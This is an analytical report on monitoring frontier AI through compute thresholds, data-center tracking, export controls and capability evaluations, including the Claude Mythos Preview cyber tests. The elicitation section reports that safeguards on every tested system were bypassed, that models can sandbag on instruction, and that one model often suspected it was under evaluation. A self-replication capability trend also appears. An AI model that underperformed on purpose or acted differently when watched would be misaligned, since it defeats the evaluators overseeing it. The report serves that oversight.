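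Lowering the threshold to catch V3 would not have helped much. *ÜberWeb* calculates that Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model small enough to run on a good home computer, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half of V3's total. The figure is so high because Qwen3-8B's developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers usually measure this by choosing a capability level, listing the models that reached it and plotting how the smallest amount of compute used fell over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this direct method to check a statistical model.

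Estimates vary widely for how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early-2026 review by Anson Ho, collects central estimates ranging from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold when it weights capability levels by judgement and 16-fold when it takes the median. Its overall estimate for the coming year is about 20-fold.

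The differences have large consequences for a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the requirement kept falling at a constant rate, it would reach lower levels after these times:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Until one H100 can do it in a year |
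|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 4 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2 years |

*The Closing Window* concludes that thresholds would have to keep falling and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, monitoring compute would probably no longer be feasible.

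The higher rates are doubtful, partly because the direct method has few data points and a coincidence can dominate them. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement. Ho also notes that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar.

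Part of the explanation may be that the gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes, the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer that nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. In the experiments, the advantage of transformers grew with compute, from 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds, someone with a small cluster gains much less from algorithmic progress than the yearly averages suggest, and the last column of the table is too pessimistic.

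The study's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolates from them to 10^23. It also did not experimentally test the effect of better data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress. Small developers can benefit, for example, by training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The safest conclusion is that a threshold loses much of its meaning within one to three years, so any law that sets one should include a way to change it.

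### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Until about 2024, developers typically used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended counting pre-training alone, also because developers repeated the later stages so often that measuring them would be impractical. That was reasonable in May 2024, but R1's results show why leaving out the later stages is no longer safe.

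Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training now needs $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI apparently used this to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks with less total training compute. An indicator based on training compute would still have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

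Grok 4 had the largest known pre-training run, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that it was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, yet their abilities improved faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

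Training compute for frontier language models is still growing and, according to the same page, has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that labs would soon return to larger runs, because compute for reinforcement learning was growing so quickly (perhaps tenfold every four months) that it would no longer be a small part of the budget.

When that happens, a single compute total will become harder to interpret. A model learns from every word in pre-training, but on a long task with one pass-or-fail grade, it may generate a million tokens to receive less than one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question). *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that on such tasks a FLOP of reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information as a FLOP of pre-training. R1's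 gains from little compute are consistent with this, since a little information can be very valuable if it teaches a model to use what it already knows. Two runs of 10^26 FLOP may therefore produce very different models if they divide their compute differently between the stages.

The formulas for pre-training compute also need adjusting for reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one, and a developer may generate many more answers than it trains on. Chip utilization is lower too. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, so applying the pre-training rate to these chip-hours would overstate the compute. A government should therefore ask developers for separate figures for pre-training and later training, which SB 53's single total does not provide.

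### Computation at the time of use

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer. DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each AIME problem repeatedly and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training.

Longer reasoning can have a larger effect. *How well does RL scale?* analyses an early reasoning model whose reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training. This training improved the model somewhat by itself, but it also taught the model to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which contributed much more of the improvement. The model's training total doesn't include the extra computation used for these longer chains.

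One advantage of this for a monitor is that the strongest abilities are at first available mainly to people with money, because getting the best performance means paying for it on every question. The delay may be short, however. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thirtyfold cost would disappear in between six months and about a year and a half. Evaluators can see what a model will later do cheaply by giving it a generous budget today, but they can't learn this from its training compute.

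### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler call training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and say it should not determine what safeguards a model needs. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then to rely on capability evaluations. Such a filter has to be easy to apply and available early. Risk estimates and capability tests track danger better, but nobody can run them before a model exists. The number of users, another candidate, is unknown until release.

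Using compute as a filter for deciding which models to evaluate is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the result is one unnecessary evaluation, and regulators can lift any precautions. It is a weaker answer to the DeepSeek case, because models that fall below the filter are never evaluated. Heim and Koessler reply that other rules can partly cover dangerous models with low compute. The EU has such a rule, which lets the Commission designate models, but officials need another indicator to decide when to use it.

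The compute threshold will also have to change over time. Lowering it would account for models needing less compute to reach a given capability, but there is also reason to raise it because the number of large models is growing. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Defining the threshold relative to the largest training run would keep that number manageable. At a tenth of the largest run, Epoch AI's median projection implies only about 11 new models to examine in 2030.

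A relative line would suit a government that wants notice of the first model to reach a new level of ability, provided that developers report planned runs in confidence. It would miss even more of the cheaper models that follow. To catch those, officials would need to add a criterion to the filter that does not depend on compute, such as a high score on a standard test by any newly released open-weight model. Testing would come too late to prevent the release, but defenders would learn within days which abilities had become available to everyone.

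## Computing clusters and investment

A computing cluster is a large group of AI chips wired together to work on the same job. A developer needs one to begin a large training run, and somebody first has to raise the money, order the chips, secure the electricity and put up a building. These steps take years, and most leave traces that outsiders can find.

| Step | What outsiders can observe | Time before a new model |
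|---|---|---|
| Capital commitments | Company filings, spending forecasts | Up to 4 years or more |
| Power connection | Grid requests, generator permits, substations | 1 to 4 years |
| Building | Local permits, satellite images | 1 to 4 years |
| Chip purchase | Suppliers' sales figures | 5 months to 1 year |
| Working cluster | Cooling equipment, power use | 2 to 9 months |
| Training run | Almost nothing, unless the developer reports it | Up to 9 months |

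Lead times from construction or chip sales to a trained model are rough sums of separate stages. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts work about three months after its sale. Training then takes between about two months, as with Llama 3.1 405B, and nine months, beyond which a run makes no economic sense. xAI's Colossus cluster fits these figures. It reached 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and xAI released Grok-3, trained there, five months later.

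### Capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They plan to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, which is nearly three times the level of two years ago according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracked how the forecasts changed during the year.

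| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Companies disclose contracts that run much further ahead than their annual forecasts. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, including orders for equipment, and another $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. Together these were more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026. Meta will start paying rent on new data centers in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, so its investors already know about capacity that is two or three years away.

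These totals are hard to compare between companies. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (2026), points out that Meta's future commitments include consumer hardware, while Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licenses. Even capital spending covers more than one business, and Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet gives a more useful breakdown of its infrastructure spending, with about 65% going to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. A government should ask the other companies for the same split, because servers can be running within months, while a building site indicates capacity a year or more away.

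Spending can also change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in, so further growth depends partly on lenders and shareholders. A rise in interest rates could slow construction without slowing AI research. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a case study of Anthropic's expansion, which found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

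### Chips and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Computing power is a better measure than the number of chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

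Sales figures can lag behind shipments. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips by the autumn, but its most recent accounts, for the quarter ending in July, contained no Rubin sales. A ministry that got shipment data directly from the few large suppliers would not have to wait for published accounts.

Requests for grid connections give earlier notice, since a large site normally needs one. Many American projects are stuck waiting to connect, according to the Institute for Progress' *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, and a project's place in the queue is a poor guide to when it will open. Grid regulators are starting to treat data centers as a separate category. In July 2026, the US energy regulator ordered the body that writes grid reliability standards to address "computational loads", according to the National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards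 That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The regulator is concerned with reliability, but the resulting records could also help an AI monitoring office.

Power use understates the growth of computing. Since 2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI site has doubled every 10 months (2.3-fold growth a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months (3.3-fold). The difference comes from better chips, which raise computation per watt about 1.4-fold each year.

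### How Epoch AI sizes a data center from outside

Epoch AI's researchers first find candidate sites through news, company announcements and satellite images. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof, backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then proceeds from heat to chips. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can hold. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

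computing equipment's power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The next step is

number of chips = computing equipment's power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead),

where the server overhead covers memory, networking and other equipment. For many servers Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a building with 100 megawatts (MW) for computing could run about 57,000 chips that draw one kilowatt each. Unless the company has disclosed its chips, the researchers infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed.

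At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of power capacity for computing, 199,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $9 billion. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds and computing 4.5-fold, so most of the projected growth in computing comes from assumptions about future chips, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI calculates the cost by multiplying power capacity by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so the cost is not independent evidence.

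About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The large errors come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external cooling, so the model does not cover it. Construction plans also change; Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025.

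A government could do this work itself or pay for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, and that Epoch AI's public method does not detail how to interpret the images. Unlike either organization, officials can require a grid operator to disclose a site's actual power use.

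### The growth of clusters

The usual baseline for cluster size is the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), compiled from public sources. It contains 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which was on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and power needs doubled annually. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware, 300 MW of power and a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

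The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Its authors considered the overall distribution representative, with 75% of capacity in the United States and 15% in China, but coverage varied between companies and sectors. The dataset included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

Growth has since been somewhat faster. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second, about a quarter above the trend that Pilz and colleagues found. By November the largest site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. Data coverage has also improved. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its data center database included 46% of AI computing capacity in use worldwide, although the true share could be anywhere from 30%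 to 79%.

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, briefly set a legal threshold for computing clusters in the United States. It required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second to report its location and computing power. That is about 101,000 H100s, or half as many if counted using the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that developers increasingly use for training. By the higher count, Colossus was roughly at the threshold in September 2024. By June 2026, about 25 sites in Epoch AI's database were above it.

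The order counted only machines in a single data center. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are now outgrowing single sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centers in different regions. A developer could assemble a cluster well above the order's 10^20 threshold from sites that each fell below it. A new threshold would have to count the combined computing capacity of linked sites.

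### What the build-up can warn of

Investment gives more notice than any other indicator, which matters because hiring evaluators, building secure test facilities and negotiating access to unreleased models can each take a year or more. Large construction projects are also difficult to fake or hide, partly because a single site can use as much electricity as a city. Benchmark results are easier to manipulate, since a developer can tune a model to a benchmark in weeks.

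Cluster size also limits how large a training run can be. At 40% utilization, 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than seven times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI. An official who knows when such a site will open can work out the earliest date a single site could complete a run of that size.

Officials cannot tell from a cluster's size whether the next model will be better at biology, hacking or writing advertisements. Developers also do not have to use their full capacity. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Monitoring large clusters also misses small training runs. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, roughly 2% of the old American reporting threshold, and a building housing that many chips would not stand out in a satellite image.

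Much of the money also pays for serving customers. Amazon justifies its spending by citing demand for its cloud services, and Meta has told investors that its Muse AI takes a lot of computing to run. Colossus 2 has at least three users, so none of them has the whole site for training. Developers mostly keep confidential how they divide computing between training and serving, and they can change the division without any visible work at the site.

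Capital spending is a poor trigger for government action, because it is hard to name a decision that a minister would make at $740 billion but not at $640 billion. A calendar of when each large site will open, and for which developer, is much more useful, because an evaluation body can use it to plan staffing and requests for access.

### Chips in one country, users in another

Such a calendar depends on knowing who will use each site, which is the hardest thing to observe from outside. Cloud companies rent out chips over the internet, so a developer can train a model on another continent without owning any chips there. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, which xAI built and used to train Grok-3. Satellite images would not have shown this change of user.

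The problem is more serious when the user is in a country that is not supposed to have the chips. Epoch AI estimated that the DayOne site at Nusajaya, in Malaysia, grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, but did not name its users. It estimated that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, one of the larger ones in China, had about 130,000. If Chinese developers rented even half of a site like Nusajaya, a count of the chips in China would miss more capacity than Zhangbei holds. Pilz and colleagues gave the same warning about their national shares, since many systems in their dataset are open to remote users.

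American export controls had a similar gap. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 that reaffirmed this. But the requirement depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to a Chinese one.

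A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required certain license applicants to list their remote users in China and seven other places, including users with parent companies based there. Under the rule, officials get these names only from companies that apply for a license.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), released a broader rule on November 15 to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. It took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement also applies if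 the data center takes on such customers later.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is less than 1/130 of the 2023 reporting threshold, and the rule counts linked data centers together. Even so, a data center just under the limit could rent a Chinese developer enough computing power to pre-train V3 in about five months at the efficiency DeepSeek reported.

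The deadline for existing arrangements may be the most valuable part of the rule for monitoring. Data centers that already provide this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. If they comply, the government will get a nearly complete count of rented capacity. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Where it exempts American companies, exporters must still report the shipments.

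Compliance is the weak point, because an operator that admits to having Chinese customers may lose them. An exporter needs a license only if it knows about the prohibited use, which gives customers a reason to rent through intermediaries. The rule also covers only chips under American control. If it pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips, the government will learn less about them from license records, and satellite estimates will matter more. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

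Black-market chip prices can partly show whether the controls are working. Shortly before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its partners and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. A sustained fall in that price while the rule was in force could mean that smugglers had found a new route or that Chinese developers had found enough computing elsewhere. Officials would need the rental records to tell which.

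## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Chip counts and budgets don't show whether a model is good at dangerous skills such as hacking or virology. To find out, evaluators have to give the model tasks and see how well it does. A structured test of this kind is called a capability evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run these tests since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

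### Kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions. AISI keeps two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

A model that can answer questions may still be unable to use its knowledge, so evaluators also set longer tasks, such as writing complete instructions for an experiment. In agent tasks, the model has to act using tools. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a long sequence of actions without help. In a human uplift study, researchers give an AI model to one group of people but not to another, then compare how well the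 groups do.

Human studies take much longer than question sets, but they are closer to the harm that worries governments. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes three ways to use the results. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply the skill that experts say most would-be attackers lack. A threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack.

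Comparing a model with an older one is usually conclusive only when the model is behind the frontier. A government that wants warning of new dangers is mostly interested in frontier models, so it will need the slower and more expensive methods.

### A simulated attack on a company

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that mimics a small company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on it, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with network access and an objective. AISI lets recent models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and usually gives each model ten attempts. It plots the number of steps completed against the tokens used.

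Counting steps distinguishes a model that gets halfway through the range from one that fails at the start. But the range has no security staff trying to stop the attack, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that a model able to complete the range can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

### Instructions for a laboratory procedure

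In one of AISI's biology tests, a model must write detailed instructions, known as a protocol, for a procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses. Two AI models grade the protocol out of ten. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing, so the procedure would not work. AISI checked this scoring by trying selected protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

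AISI also asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some with the help of a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this ratio would imply about 54% in the group with the model. The effect is large, but writing a protocol is much easier than carrying one out.

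### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools and running time. Much of this effort goes into the "scaffold", the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a task into parts. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimized one to reach a 25% success rate.

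A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might succeed with a different prompt, other tools or a larger budget. AISI acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, does not give them as much computation as they could use, and does not always build a custom scaffold, whereas someone who stole a model could do all three.

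Chance also makes failures less informative. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a range on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is

(1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 11%.

An attacker who tried the task five times with this model would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, but an evaluator could easily conclude that the model cannot do it.

Evaluators often test models with their safeguards switched off, even if the public product refuses to help with hacking. They do this mainly because safeguards can fail, and the test indicates what a persistent attacker might eventually get. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the forbidden information it obtained was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have provided. Getting around the safeguards took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more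 than seven hours on another released six months later.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that reasoned about underperforming without being told to, although its method could have missed models that did not write such reasoning down. In 96% of cases in a later AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

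A test result sets a lower bound on the model's ability at the task, but not on the danger it poses. A model that takes over an undefended network in a test might fail against a defended one, so a test can underestimate the model's ability and still overestimate the harm it could cause.

### Precursors and leading indicators

Apollo Research proposes tracking precursory capabilities, the skills a model must have before it can take a dangerous action. These would be arranged in zones from basic abilities to "red lines", so that a government would be notified about a model several times before it became dangerous.

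Under this proposal, government institutes would guard the information more closely the nearer a skill was to a red line, and would alert foreign counterparts that could keep it secret. Companies could also tie their safety measures to precursors instead of waiting for the final threshold. But it is hard to know which skills an attack requires. If experts wrongly believe that a certain skill is essential, a model could stay in a low zone while learning to carry out the attack without it.

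The Frontier Model Forum recommends general knowledge tests such as MMLU and GPQA as "valuable leading indicators of capability improvements", because they can reveal jumps that specialized tests miss. It also suggests measuring perplexity (how well a model predicts the next token) on scientific or technical text. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, before ordinary tests become useful.

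General tests stop distinguishing between models once the best ones all score near the maximum, as has happened with MMLU. Perplexity still changes as models improve, but only the developer can measure it on an unreleased model, and predicting biology papers better is very different from being able to help make a weapon. Both measures are most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test.

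### What the trends show

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of AISI's results, covering models released up to October 2025.

| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a human an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
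| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below human experts (2022) | 60% above human experts |

Models improved in every area, and in 2025 AISI saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task for the first time. But the figures are already old. The report found that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required several steps in a row, and four months later a model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

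Outsiders cannot check these trends against recent American results, because CAISSI no longer publishes its research.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Because of its hacking ability, Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. In AISI's first published tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

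A cyberattack generally requires finding a flaw in a program and building an exploit that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately. To measure skill at building exploits, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An official extrapolating the trend would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026.

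The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because every public benchmark for that skill was saturated. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and with that much extra searching, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

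There was less room for this effect in curl, which is heavily audited and had already been scanned by other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, considered the model as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws were serious. This could still matter a great deal in practice, since people have to check each reported flaw.

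#### What earlier tests had shown

Governments had good reason to expect rapid progress. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that found the best models before Mythos Preview could complete about half of the hacking tasks that took human experts three hours. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

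AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both of those trends. Governments could therefore see the direction and approximate speed of progress from the earlier tests, but not the size of the next step.

The commentator Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. Mowshowitz considers that renewed ability the real break. If so, officials who had notice of an unusually large training run could have expected an unusually large jump, but they could not have known from the notice that hacking would be the ability of most concern.

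#### How much warning governments had

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release but has not published the date it first had access. Its first test used an early version of the model. That version could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The version that Glasswing's participants received on April 7 completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. AISI's first results therefore understated the ability of the model that companies were about to use.

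On June 9, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Officials who first learned of Mythos Preview's abilities from its announcement had nine weeks before the public could use a similar model. They had somewhat longer before anyone could download one. If open-weight developers lagged by the four to seven months AISI had measured for recent models, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

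Nine weeks is enough to fix urgent flaws but not to rebuild a hospital system's defenses. Governments had those nine weeks only because Anthropic held the model back. If Anthropic had released it to everyone on April 7, they would have had only whatever notice they received before that date.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

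Test scores from the same period would have suggested otherwise. Human experts scored 44% on AISI's questions about fixing common problems with biology experiments, while the best models in 2025 scored about 83%. AISI's non-experts had also written much better protocols with AI. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work depends heavily on manual skill and on noticing what has gone wrong, which written tests mostly don't measure. For example, a novice who does not realize that a sample is contaminated will not ask the model what to do about it.

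The models may still have helped the novices, because the trial could reliably detect only a large benefit. Suppose the researchers had divided the novices evenly, and 10% of the comparison group had completed the tasks. About 28% of the AI group would have had to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit. It would more likely than not have missed a doubling from 10% to 20%, which a government would consider a serious increase in risk.

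AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These findings are compatible with the trial, because some of the novices might have succeeded without AI, and the most diligent participants may have asked the most questions.

Hacking tests are probably better evidence of real harm than biology tests, because a model can carry out an attack itself and a computer can check whether the attack worked. In biology, a person still has to do the work. Officials should give less weight to a high score on a biology question set until a trial with people confirms it. That confirmation will take time. When Hong and colleagues published their results, the models they had tested were more than half a year old.

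### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber set on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. AISI could no longer estimate precisely how long a task either model could handle, because its tasks were too short.

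Saturation can also hide a difference between models. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap in hacking ability between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some observers argued that Mythos Preview was no better, but they relied partly on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum and partly on results from the early version of Mythos Preview.

Some tests have a highest achievable score below 100%. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can exploit 898 real software flaws, but estimates that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. A score of 60% would therefore be close to the maximum, although an official who saw only the number might think the model had a lot of room to improve.

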